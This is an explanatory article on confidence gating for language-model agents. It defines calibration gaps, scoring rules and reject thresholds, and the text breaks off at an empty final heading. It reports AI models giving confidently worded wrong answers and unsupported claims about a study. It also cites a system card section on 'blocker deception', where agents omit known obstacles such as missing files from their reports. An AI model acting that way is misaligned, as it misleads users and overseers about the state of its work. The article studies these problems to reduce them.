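# Agents that track the gap between stated and actual confidence and block unhedged claims

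## Stated confidence, actual confidence and accuracy

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, to work through a task by searching, reading files and running code, and to report what it found. Its reports read equally well whether they are right or wrong. Some agent designs try to address this problem by tracking three numbers for every claim the agent is about to make: how confident the claim sounds, how much confidence the agent's evidence supports, and the difference between them. When the difference is too large, the software prevents the agent from stating the claim as plain fact, and the agent has to gather more information, hedge or decline to answer. Most existing systems implement only part of this design.

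Suppose a user asks an agent when the bridge in a small town opened, and the agent answers, without hedging, that it opened in 1931. The bridge actually opened in 1934. Someone then asks the same model the same question ten more times, with random sampling switched on so that its answers can vary. It gives 1931 four times, 1934 three times, 1929 twice and 1936 once. This variation is evidence that the first answer should have been hedged, and the software could have collected that evidence before the user saw the answer.

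### Two differences

*Stated confidence* is the probability a listener would infer from the words or numbers the agent uses to make a claim. An *unhedged claim*, one made with no sign of doubt, has a stated confidence close to 100%. A *hedge* is a phrase or number the agent uses to show how unsure it is. Listeners interpret phrases differently ("probably" might mean 60% to one and 85% to another), so any system that tracks stated confidence needs a rule for turning phrases into numbers.

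*Actual confidence* is the probability of being right that the agent's own signals or record support. For the bridge answer it might be 40%. The word "actual" is slightly misleading, because this number can't be read directly from the model and always has to be estimated. Two methods can give different estimates for the same claim. *Accuracy* is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. It applies to the group rather than to any one claim, since a single claim is either right or wrong.

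The *calibration gap* for a claim is its stated confidence minus its actual confidence. If a listener takes an unhedged answer to mean 97% confidence and the samples support 40%, the gap is +57 points. A positive gap means overclaiming and a negative one underclaiming. The gap measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its grounds, but testing whether those grounds are reliable requires comparing actual confidence with accuracy. If claims that look 40% likely on the samples turn out right only 25% of the time, actual confidence is 15 points too high, and an agent that reported it faithfully would still mislead people.

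The two differences add up to the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Here that gap is 72 points, of which 57 come from overclaiming and 15 from bad grounds. Most tests measure only the total, because they record the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right, but not the signals in between. A model that states 97% confidence and is right a quarter of the time may have ignored good signals or had no good signals to use, and these problems need quite different remedies.

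Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They distinguish a model's linguistic uncertainty, the doubt expressed in its wording, from its intrinsic uncertainty, how likely it is to produce a conflicting answer if asked again. They call a match between the two "faithful uncertainty" and argue that it is feasible in principle because both are internal to the system, whereas eliminating error requires the output to match the world.

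Intrinsic uncertainty in their sense is not quite a probability of being right. If four samples in ten agree on an answer, it doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being true. To estimate that chance, somebody has to check a batch of earlier answers and count how often the ones with four-in-ten agreement were correct. Statisticians call this recalibration, and every estimate of actual confidence needs some version of it.

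### Estimating actual confidence

*Token probability* is the confidence signal that takes the least computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software with access to those probabilities can read how probable "1931" was when the model wrote it. But the probability applies to one wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability among several phrasings of one answer, so that each has a low probability even though the model is confident in the answer.

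Training also distorts the number. After a model has learned from raw text, its developers post-train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that models are well calibrated before post-training and lose some of that calibration during it, because alignment methods push the model towards its single most likely answer.

*Sampling consistency*, the method used in the bridge example, means asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer recurs. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of samples. It also measures only repeatability, and a model that picked up a wrong date from a widely copied web page will repeat that date in every sample.

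Counting also requires a decision about when two answers are the same. *Semantic entropy* handles this by grouping the samples by meaning, so that "it opened in 1931" and "1931 was the opening year" land in one group. It then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups as minus the sum, over all groups, of p × log p, where p is a group's share of the samples (some versions weight the samples by their token probabilities). For the bridge, shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85 bits. With ten samples, the entropy can range from 0 bits, when all have the same meaning, to 3.32 bits, when all have different meanings.

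This still misses errors that the model repeats every time. Spread in the answers also doesn't always indicate ignorance. If the bridge opened to trains in one year and to cars in another, a well-informed model may give both dates. For this reason, Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence number is not enough to choose between hedges such as "it depends what you mean by opened" and "I don't remember".

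A *probe* avoids the repeated sampling. It is a small classifier trained to predict whether a model's answer will be correct from its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing the answer. Training one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The main worry is that probes learn patterns specific to their training material. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which truthfulness probes generalise poorly, and others that found models making factual errors with high internal confidence. They conclude that the activations often lack the information needed to separate right from wrong. Others hold that the information is there and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single internal marker of truth covers the long tail of rare facts, but they do not claim to have shown this.

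One can also ignore the inside of the model and use the agent's past record, meaning how often it has been right on similar claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited six companies' models on questions answered from a folder of finance documents. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly answered 91.7% of the questions that needed two linked look-ups and 38.1% of those that needed five. Given that record, the agent should not be allowed to answer a five-look-up question in a tone of certainty.

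The model scored 57.1% on the same five-step questions when the irrelevant files were removed, so an accuracy record from folders without such files would overstate its chances in a folder that has them. The sample is small (seven questions, three runs each), and the question writers labelled the number of look-ups, which an agent at work would have to guess.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on 120 core papers, points out that no internal signal can estimate the part of an agent's uncertainty that comes from noisy tools and changing environments. For example, if a search returns an outdated page, every sample will agree with the page.

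When a model is asked how sure it is, the number it gives is a statement like any other, so it counts as stated confidence. The number may carry information, and some systems use it as a signal, but anyone who wants to treat it as an estimate of actual confidence has to check it against outcomes first.

### Ten answers, three scores

A single answer cannot show whether a confidence level was reasonable, because claims made at 60% confidence should be wrong about 40% of the time. Confidence scores therefore use many answers, though ten are enough to show the arithmetic. In this made-up table, three agents answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

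| Answers | Outcome | Constant agent | Two-level agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 6, 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 8, 9, 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 30 points |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

*Calibration error* is the difference between confidence and accuracy over many claims. The usual method groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the difference in each group, giving larger groups more weight. The two-level agent is right on four of its five answers at 80% and two of its five at 40%, so both differences are zero. The overconfident agent's confidence is 15 points too high in one group and 45 in the other, so its calibration error is 30 points.

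The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the constant agent, each right answer scores 0.4² = 0.16 and each wrong one scores 0.6² = 0.36, so six right answers and four wrong ones average 0.24.

*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For the two-level agent, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, which gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

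The constant agent, an example Yona and colleagues also use, always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. But its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which of the ten answers to double-check, and a rule that blocks answers below some confidence level would block all ten or none.

The overconfident agent does much worse than the constant agent on two of the three scores, but it is easier to repair because it already ranks the answers as well as the two-level agent does. Replacing its 95% with 80% and its 85% with 40% turns it into the two-level agent. The constant agent can't be repaired this way because it gives every answer the same number. The Brier score combines both faults, poor ranking and inaccurate confidence levels. The overconfident agent's score of 0.31 is 0.24 for the difficulty of the questions, minus 0.04 for sorting them, plus 0.11 for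 numbers that are too high.

An AUROC of 0.71 is about what real signals achieve. Yona and colleagues found that published values on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But with a signal of this quality, many wrong answers still get high confidence, however well calibrated the signal is.

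### The evidence from 2026

Sánchez published his audit in September 2026. It used a synthetic archive of filings, credit memos and committee minutes, with 41 questions that require linking several facts. He ran one flagship model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta, three times per question. The model received only the documents that held the answer in the clean condition, and the whole archive in the buried condition. Each run had to end with an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files, so stated confidence did not have to be inferred from wording.

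In the buried condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a usable confidence number. They stated confidence of 80 or above for 120 of these (72%) and below 50 for 15. No model declined to answer, but the test did not score declining, so the models had little incentive to do so.

Sánchez himself stresses that the 72% depends on how the answers were graded. His grader checked whether each answer contained the expected string, so it marked some correct answers wrong because of their form, such as "8.4M" where the key had "8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share drops to about 50%. Confident wrong answers were still numerous under every scoring he computed, so that finding seems safe. Measured accuracy can be wrong, even though it looks like the most reliable of the three quantities, because someone has to decide which answers count as right. Mistakes in that decision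 affect every calibration figure.

In the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. It behaved almost like the constant agent in the table, but with its confidence fixed at 98%. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Its clean answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, the average was 93.5 and 88.9% were right. It gave six buried answers a confidence below 60, and only one of those was right. It was less well calibrated between 80 and 89, where about 65% of its answers were right in both conditions.

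Scores like these show only the sum of the two differences, but one detail in the audit reveals a little more. Sometimes the test software closed the search budget and made the model answer with what it had. GPT-5.6-sol gave about 25 of its 123 buried answers this way and got 44% of them right, against 88% of the answers it gave freely. It rated only five of the 123 below 90, so it must have rated at least 20 of the forced answers at 90 or more. The surrounding software can record when the budget is closed, and a system that kept such a record would have had good reason to lower the rating. This looks like overclaiming in the strict sense, because a usable signal was available and the model's stated confidence did not reflect it.

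A model can also underclaim. On a separate, easier quiz about reading values off chart images, Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with an average stated confidence of 89.3, so it underclaimed by about 8 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro overclaimed on the same quiz, with 84.3% accuracy and an average stated confidence of 97.8. A fixed discount on stated confidence would therefore be a poor correction, at least across different models and tasks.

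Sánchez concludes instead that readers should demand receipts. A receipt is a pointer from a single claim to a specific piece of evidence that a third party can open and check. He was motivated by an incident in which Fable 5, while helping him prepare the paper, gave him accurate tables of results together with three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. He treats this as a single incident. He is right that a confidence number cannot replace a receipt. The evidence behind a receipt may be thin, so having one does not settle how firmly to state a claim, but the lack of one is a fair reason to lower actual confidence.

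An agent can also overclaim by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same release, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". The summary that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the obstacles as *known*. This matters because an agent that knows a file is missing but reports the work as done, without mentioning the file, sounds more certain than its own log justifies. Estimating actual confidence in such a case requires no probe or repeated sampling, because the log already records the failed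 attempt to open the file.

OpenAI has a written rule about expressing uncertainty, though apparently a weak one. It belongs to the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Rules in the Model Spec have different levels of authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version, with "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors at the higher user level. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), bars customization and personalization from overriding any principle above guideline level. If the rule on uncertainty is still a guideline, it lacks that protection, and a product setting that asks for a decisive tone could override it.

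The bridge answer doesn't fit neatly under any one of these rules. A model that states 1931 without hedging, when four in ten of its samples give that year, has hardly lied, and it has made a factual error only if the year is wrong. It has clearly left out its uncertainty, which is the part that ranks lowest.

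## How a threshold on the gap blocks an unhedged claim

A gate is software between the model and the listener that determines which phrasings the agent may use for each claim. The model therefore no longer chooses whether to express uncertainty, as it does under a written guideline.

For each claim, the idealised gate records the stated confidence s, the actual confidence p and the calibration gap g = s − p. The gate lets the agent state the claim plainly only if g is no larger than d, a tolerance chosen by the designer. Otherwise, the agent has to search for more information, hedge or decline.

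```
answer = draft(question)
searches = 0
repeat:
    s = confidence a listener would take from the plain answer
    p = estimated probability that the answer is right
    g = s - p
    options = {assert, search, hedge, decline}
    if g > d:              remove assert
    if searches == limit:  remove search
    choice = choose(options, p)
    if choice is not search:
        return the answer in the chosen form
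    answer = revise(answer, search results)
    searches = searches + 1
```

After a search, the loop restarts and estimates p again. Without this re-check, the agent could make the claim unhedged after any search, even one that found nothing.

Suppose the agent drafts an unhedged answer with a stated confidence of s = 0.95, its evidence supports a confidence of p = 0.70, and the threshold is d = 0.10. The gap is 0.25, which exceeds the threshold, so the gate blocks the unhedged answer.

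The value of s has to come from listeners. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of an answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A gate that sets s to 0.95 for every unhedged sentence is therefore using a rough average.

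### What each option costs

The gate only blocks the unhedged claim. To choose among the remaining options, the agent needs a penalty for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong unhedged claim, 3 for a wrong hedged claim, and 1 for hedging a true claim, because the listener wastes time double-checking it. Searching has a penalty of 0.5 and raises p to 0.92, and declining has a penalty of 2.

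| Option | Expected cost | At p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | 10 × (1 − p) | 3.0 |
| Hedge | 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p | 1.6 |
| Decline | 2 | 2.0 |
| Search, then assert | 0.5 + 10 × (1 − 0.92) | 1.3 |

Searching wins. If a search costs 1.0 instead, searching and then asserting comes to 1.8, and hedging wins at 1.6.

Ignoring the option to search, plain assertion is better than hedging when 10(1 − p) < 3(1 − p) + p, which simplifies to 7(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.875. Declining is better than hedging when p is below 0.5. The earlier bridge answer, with p at 0.40, is below that threshold, and its expected loss is 2.0 for declining, 2.2 for hedging and 6.0 for asserting.

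With these numbers, an agent that minimised expected loss would never make a plain assertion when p is below 0.875. A gate with s = 0.95 and d = 0.10 blocks plain assertion only when p is below 0.85, so it would never change that agent's decision. The gate is useful when something else makes the choice, such as a language model whose training has favoured firm answers. It is also useful when nobody has specified the losses, though the choice of d then implies a guess about them.

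The threshold also has to change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and describes a system that can't make this adjustment as badly built. If the penalty for a wrong plain claim is 100 units instead of 10, asserting the claim plainly is better than hedging only above p = 0.99.

That case shows a limit of the gap rule. If s and p are both 0.95, the gap is zero, so the claim is honest and no sensible tolerance would block it. Yet at the higher stakes, asserting it carries a loss of 5 units, compared with 1.1 for hedging it. The agent therefore also needs a minimum for p when the stakes are high.

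### Why the re-check pays

If a search is assumed to raise p to 0.92, the 0.92 has to refer to whatever date the agent holds after the search. The agent can't expect a search to make 1931 itself more likely, because then it should already be more confident in 1931. But a search can replace 1931 with a better answer.

The 0.92 is also an average. Suppose four searches in five find a good source and leave the agent with an answer that is 97.5% likely to be right, while the fifth finds nothing and leaves p at 0.70. The average is still 0.92, and an agent that asserts its answer regardless still has an expected loss of 1.3. With the re-check, the gate blocks the assertion after a fruitless search, and the agent hedges instead. The expected loss falls to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.02. Even if searching adds 1.0 to the loss instead of 0.5, the total is 1.52, which is less than the 1.6 for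 hedging, so the simpler calculation undervalued searching.

Testing a draft without looking for a replacement is worth less. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes a controller in which every check multiplies the odds that an answer is right. The multiplier is the rate at which the check accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 5. A draft at p = 0.70 has a 68% chance of passing this check, which would raise p to 0.92. If it fails, p drops to 0.22 and declining has the lowest expected loss. If running the check adds a loss of 0.5, the whole procedure has an expected loss of about 1.67, slightly more than hedging at once.

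Aksu's controller is similar to the loop above. It runs whichever check or extra sample has the largest expected gain for the resources it uses, and stops when no option is worth the resources. Then it answers, or abstains if p is too low. It treats a crashed tool as a rejection and uses the model's own confidence score only as a weak starting estimate. In simulation, two checks raised reliability from 0.55 to 0.98. Real checks may do worse, because a model-based checker can miss the same errors as the model it is checking.

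The value of a search also has an upper limit. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the expected value of perfect state information, the gain from knowing the true state of affairs before acting. In the example it is 1.6, because an agent that knew the right date would lose nothing, while one that doesn't know it loses 1.6 by hedging. Once p is above 0.95, the expected loss from plain assertion is less than 0.5, so a search that adds 0.5 to the loss can't reduce the total.

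Walsh (2026), in *Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast*, tested a policy with a fixed confidence threshold, which requests one more sample when confidence is below the threshold and otherwise acts at once. *Value of Information* (2026) compared a threshold with an agent that weighs the expected benefit of each clarifying question against the burden of asking it. The threshold could do about as well, but only after researchers had tuned it by hand for each combination of task and burden.

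### Chow's rule

If the agent has only one unhedged wording, s is a constant, and the gap rule reduces to a much older rule that sets a minimum on actual confidence. The condition g > d is then the same as p < s − d, which here means p < 0.85.

C. K. Chow published an optimal system for recognizing printed characters in 1957. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for refusing to classify a character and related the error rate to the refusal rate. In its modern form, Chow's rule tells a system to abstain when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its best answer is correct, is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value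 of p is then irrelevant, so the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

A designer can use this rule without setting a penalty for refusals. She might instead fix the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, or the lowest acceptable coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule: answer when the risk is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and if necessary choose at random on the boundary. They also showed that a score that ranks answers correctly by risk is enough to build such a rule. So a designer could set a minimum confidence for an agent whose confidence numbers are all too high, provided it ranks its answers well. The gap rule requires more, because subtracting p from s makes sense only if both are probabilities.

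*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies Chow's rule by adding an instruction to the prompt to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Most current tests have no such penalty. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which amounts to a threshold of zero. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess instead of learning when to say "I don't know".

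Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow the floor itself, without a gate around it, for any target given in the prompt, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method. The model answers each question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group with six right answers and two wrong ones, each wrong answer gets a score of −1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, so the target had almost no effect on training.

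He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets, which leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends only on the ratio of the rewards. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can evidently learn to respond to the target, but 81% is well short of the highest target of 90%. The derivation assumes that the model acts on its true chance of being right, and He and colleagues warn that a trained model may not.

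### When the wording comes in degrees

The gap rule differs from the floor once the agent can choose how firmly to speak, because each wording has its own s and therefore its own minimum p. The values of s in this table are illustrative, and d is again 0.10.

| Wording | s | Lowest p allowed | Gap at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It definitely opened in 1931" | 0.99 | 0.89 | +0.29, blocked |
| "It opened in 1931" | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.25, blocked |
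| "It probably opened in 1931" | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.05, allowed |
| "It may have opened in 1931" | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20, allowed |

A single confidence floor of 0.85 would stop the agent from saying anything at p = 0.70, even though it has something useful to say. The gap rule lets it say "probably". Some existing systems choose between stronger and weaker wordings in this way. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes one that stores several confidence scores and a source label for each claim, but it does not store the gap.

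For graded wording, the gap also follows directly from a loss function, much as Chow's rule follows from the losses assigned to errors and refusals. Suppose the loss for a claim is its Brier score, (s − y)², with y marking the outcome as before. The expected loss is then (s − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the gap squared, and the agent can't change the second without learning more. Under this loss, the best wording therefore has s = p, and a tolerance of 0.10 limits the avoidable loss from overclaiming to 0.01. Plain assertion at p = 0.70 has an avoidable loss of 0.0625.

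### The sign of the gap

The Brier score penalizes underclaiming as much as overclaiming by the same amount, but the remedies are opposite, and careless phrasing can confuse them. For example, an instruction to hedge whenever "confidence falls short of accuracy" is backwards, because an agent that is right more often than its stated confidence implies is underclaiming and should drop the hedge.

Suppose the agent says "I think it opened in 1931, but I'm not certain", with s = 0.60, and its evidence supports p = 0.90. The gap is −0.30. A gate that uses only the size of the gap and always forces a hedge would weaken a claim that is already too weak. Under the original penalties, hedging this claim carries a penalty of 1.2 and asserting it carries 1.0, so the agent should make the wording firmer.

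The signed rule g > d avoids this mistake but does not address underclaiming. A complete gate would have a second branch that strengthens the wording when g falls below −d, as it did in some cases in Sánchez's chart quiz.

The absolute gap between stated and actual confidence is reasonable for measurement. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score each response as 1 minus the average absolute gap across its claims, so the score falls both when a model fails to hedge and when it hedges needlessly. A gate meant to block only unhedged claims needs the signed gap, because the absolute gap doesn't show whether stated confidence is too high or too low.

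### Noise in the estimate

In practice the software has to estimate p, often from a handful of samples. If the true rate of agreement is p and the software draws n samples, the standard error of its estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.70 and eight samples, this is √(0.21/8), or about 0.16, which is larger than both the tolerance of 0.10 and the 0.15 between p and the floor. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 0.21/0.0025 = 84 samples. Yona, Aharoni and Geva used 20 per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.10 at p = 0.70. An error of that size does little harm in an average over thousands of questions, but it can change whether a gate blocks an individual claim.

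If the software treats the agreement rate as p, the gate often makes mistakes when there are few samples. With eight samples, an answer clears the floor of 0.85 when at least seven agree. The gate would then wrongly allow a plain assertion about 26% of the time if the answer's true rate is 0.70, and wrongly block one about 13% of the time if the true rate is 0.92. With 84 samples, it would allow the 0.70 answer less than once in a thousand attempts.

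Re-checking can make an unhedged claim more likely to pass by luck. Suppose the agent runs two searches that find nothing, and the software draws eight fresh samples each time round the loop. The answer at 0.70 then has three chances to clear the floor, and it clears it at least once about 59% of the time. A careful implementation would keep the old samples and add new ones to them unless the search has changed the evidence.

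The gate can also take account of its own uncertainty. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), each agent keeps a probability distribution over its own reliability and speaks only if it is likely enough that its reliability exceeds a critical level. In the bridge example, if all agreement rates start out equally likely, eight matching samples out of eight give only a 77% probability that the true rate is above 0.85. Reaching 90% would take 14 matching samples in a row. This seems to me better than comparing a raw estimate with a threshold, though it takes more computation.

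More samples remove only sampling noise. If agreement among samples is a poor guide to truth for some kind of question, 84 samples will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. For an agent, this might mean a higher floor for dates about small towns than for dates about capital cities. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that when the answering system is limited in what it can represent, the best rule for abstaining is not a threshold on that system's own confidence. The estimate of p should then come from a separate component.

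### Hedging everything

An agent can satisfy the gap rule without becoming more informative. If it puts "I could be wrong about this, but it's possible that" in front of every sentence, s is always low, g never exceeds d and the gate never blocks anything. Declining every question also satisfies the rule. He and colleagues define success as reaching the target accuracy on the questions that the model answers, and a model that answers nothing can't fail that test. They therefore add that the model should answer whenever the expected reward is positive.

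Penalising underclaiming helps only to a limited extent. Yona, Aharoni and Geva average their score as if the model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, and the best combination of model and prompt they tested scored 0.70. By the same formula, an agent that expressed 50% confidence in every claim would score 0.75, higher than any of them. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that some calibration measures even give forecasters a reason to hedge strategically.

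The problem shows up more reliably in the cost table. On a hundred claims with p = 0.98, an agent that hedges them all loses 104 units, while one that asserts them all loses 20. Anyone testing a gate should therefore report both the size of the remaining gap and how many true claims the agent still states plainly.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The parts of this design are old, but none of the earlier works described here combines all three numbers with a rule that blocks unhedged claims. Several set a minimum for internal confidence, p, but don't measure stated confidence, s. In *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images* (2014), a software agent whose internal confidence drops below a threshold stops acting and goes back to observing experts, an early form of compulsory information-gathering.

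In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list "calibrated confidence reports" as the second of 29 research directions. They ask for systems whose confidence roughly matches their success rate. A system with low confidence could then shut down, act conservatively, request feedback or be placed under closer human oversight. They also want "meta calibration", meaning that systems account for their own imperfect calibration.

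All of those responses depend on p alone. The gap appears only in an analogy, where Bob sells investments that he says have over a 95% chance of doubling, but only 65% of them double. Alice looks up his record and stops believing him. She has compared s with an estimate of p and found a gap of at least 30 points, but she makes this comparison as the listener, and nothing stops Bob from making the claim.

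Other researchers measure the gap without using it to block claims. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between listeners' confidence and the model's the "calibration gap". In their illustration, a listener has 0.95 confidence in an answer when the model has 0.46. In an experiment, they narrowed the gap by matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compares a model's internal certainty with the assertiveness of its language and leaves the remedy to later work.

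The "Calibration Gap" that Qi and Lerman (2026) define in *Confident but Conflicted* is closest to the notation used here. It is the model's self-reported confidence minus its internal certainty, so positive values mean overconfidence. They compute internal certainty from how the model spreads its probability over a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". This certainty isn't the probability of being right. For example, a model split evenly between two of the seven options gets a certainty of 0.64, although each option has only a 50% share. A tolerance on this gap would therefore need recalibrating before it corresponded to an error rate.

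*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studied people solving problems with AI. It recommends training, peer review or a senior colleague's review when the gap between their perceived correctness and what it calls provable correctness grows too large. On one problem, perceived correctness was 93.8% and provable correctness was 80.0%, a gap of 13.8 points. Actual accuracy was only 47.8%, so the gap that would trigger the intervention was less than a third of the 46-point difference between perceived correctness and actual accuracy.

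*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the oldest systems of this kind, and the closest to a complete one. It was built for BlenderBot, a chatbot that answered only about 5% of the paper's trivia questions correctly. A trained calibrator predicted from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was right, and a second model rewrote the answer in a confident or a doubtful tone. The system used the confident tone only when the predicted probability of a right answer was above 0.375. Among answers that human judges rated as confident, the share that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

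The number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, out of 3,793, and the number that were both confident and right fell from roughly 145 to 28. This loss was probably unavoidable with such a weak chatbot. The cut-off was also very lenient by the standard of the gap rule. If a confident tone conveys 0.95, a floor of 0.375 allows a gap of nearly 0.6.

Mielke and colleagues measured s and estimated p, but they didn't need to store g because their system set the tone directly from p, leaving no independent s to compare with it. Storing g is useful when the wording comes from a model that the surrounding software can check but can't reliably steer.

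## Measuring and correcting the gap inside a language model

Software with access to a model's activations can make the model sound less sure while it is still writing, instead of blocking the finished sentence. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a system that estimates how unsure the model sounds and how widely its sampled answers disagree, then uses the difference to set how strongly it corrects the wording. The system doesn't block claims, so any unhedged claim left after the correction still reaches the user.

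The experiments used three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the main experiment was repeated on Llama-3.1-70B. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) All four are far behind the best models of late 2026. The questions needed short factual answers and came from three public collections, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. PopQA, built from the Wikidata database, was the hardest for every model.

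### Verbal and semantic uncertainty

Ji and colleagues define the *verbal uncertainty* of an utterance as

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where P is the proposition, U is the wording and C is the context, here the question. Pr is the listener's probability for the proposition, so verbal uncertainty is 1 minus stated confidence. If someone asks for the 29th largest city in England, "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" express the same proposition, but the second has higher verbal uncertainty.

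The researchers used a language model in place of the listener to score how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, with refusals at 0. They averaged the scores over several answers to the same question. In the prompt, they invited the model being tested to hedge if it was unsure, so the scores may show more doubt than it would express without that invitation. This would make the measured gap too small.

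The gap is semantic entropy minus verbal uncertainty. Semantic entropy is calculated over ten sampled answers and divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. The bridge answers, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, have a semantic entropy of 0.56. If the plain answer "1931" has a verbal uncertainty of 0.03, the gap is 0.53. A positive gap again means overclaiming.

This scaled entropy isn't a probability of error. A model that gives two dates five times each scores only 0.30, although at least half of its answers must be wrong if only one date is correct. The gap for an unhedged answer would then be only 0.27, even though such an answer has, on average, at most a 50% chance of being right. Ji and colleagues don't convert entropy into a probability of being right, so it is only a rough proxy for actual confidence.

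### Finding a direction for doubt

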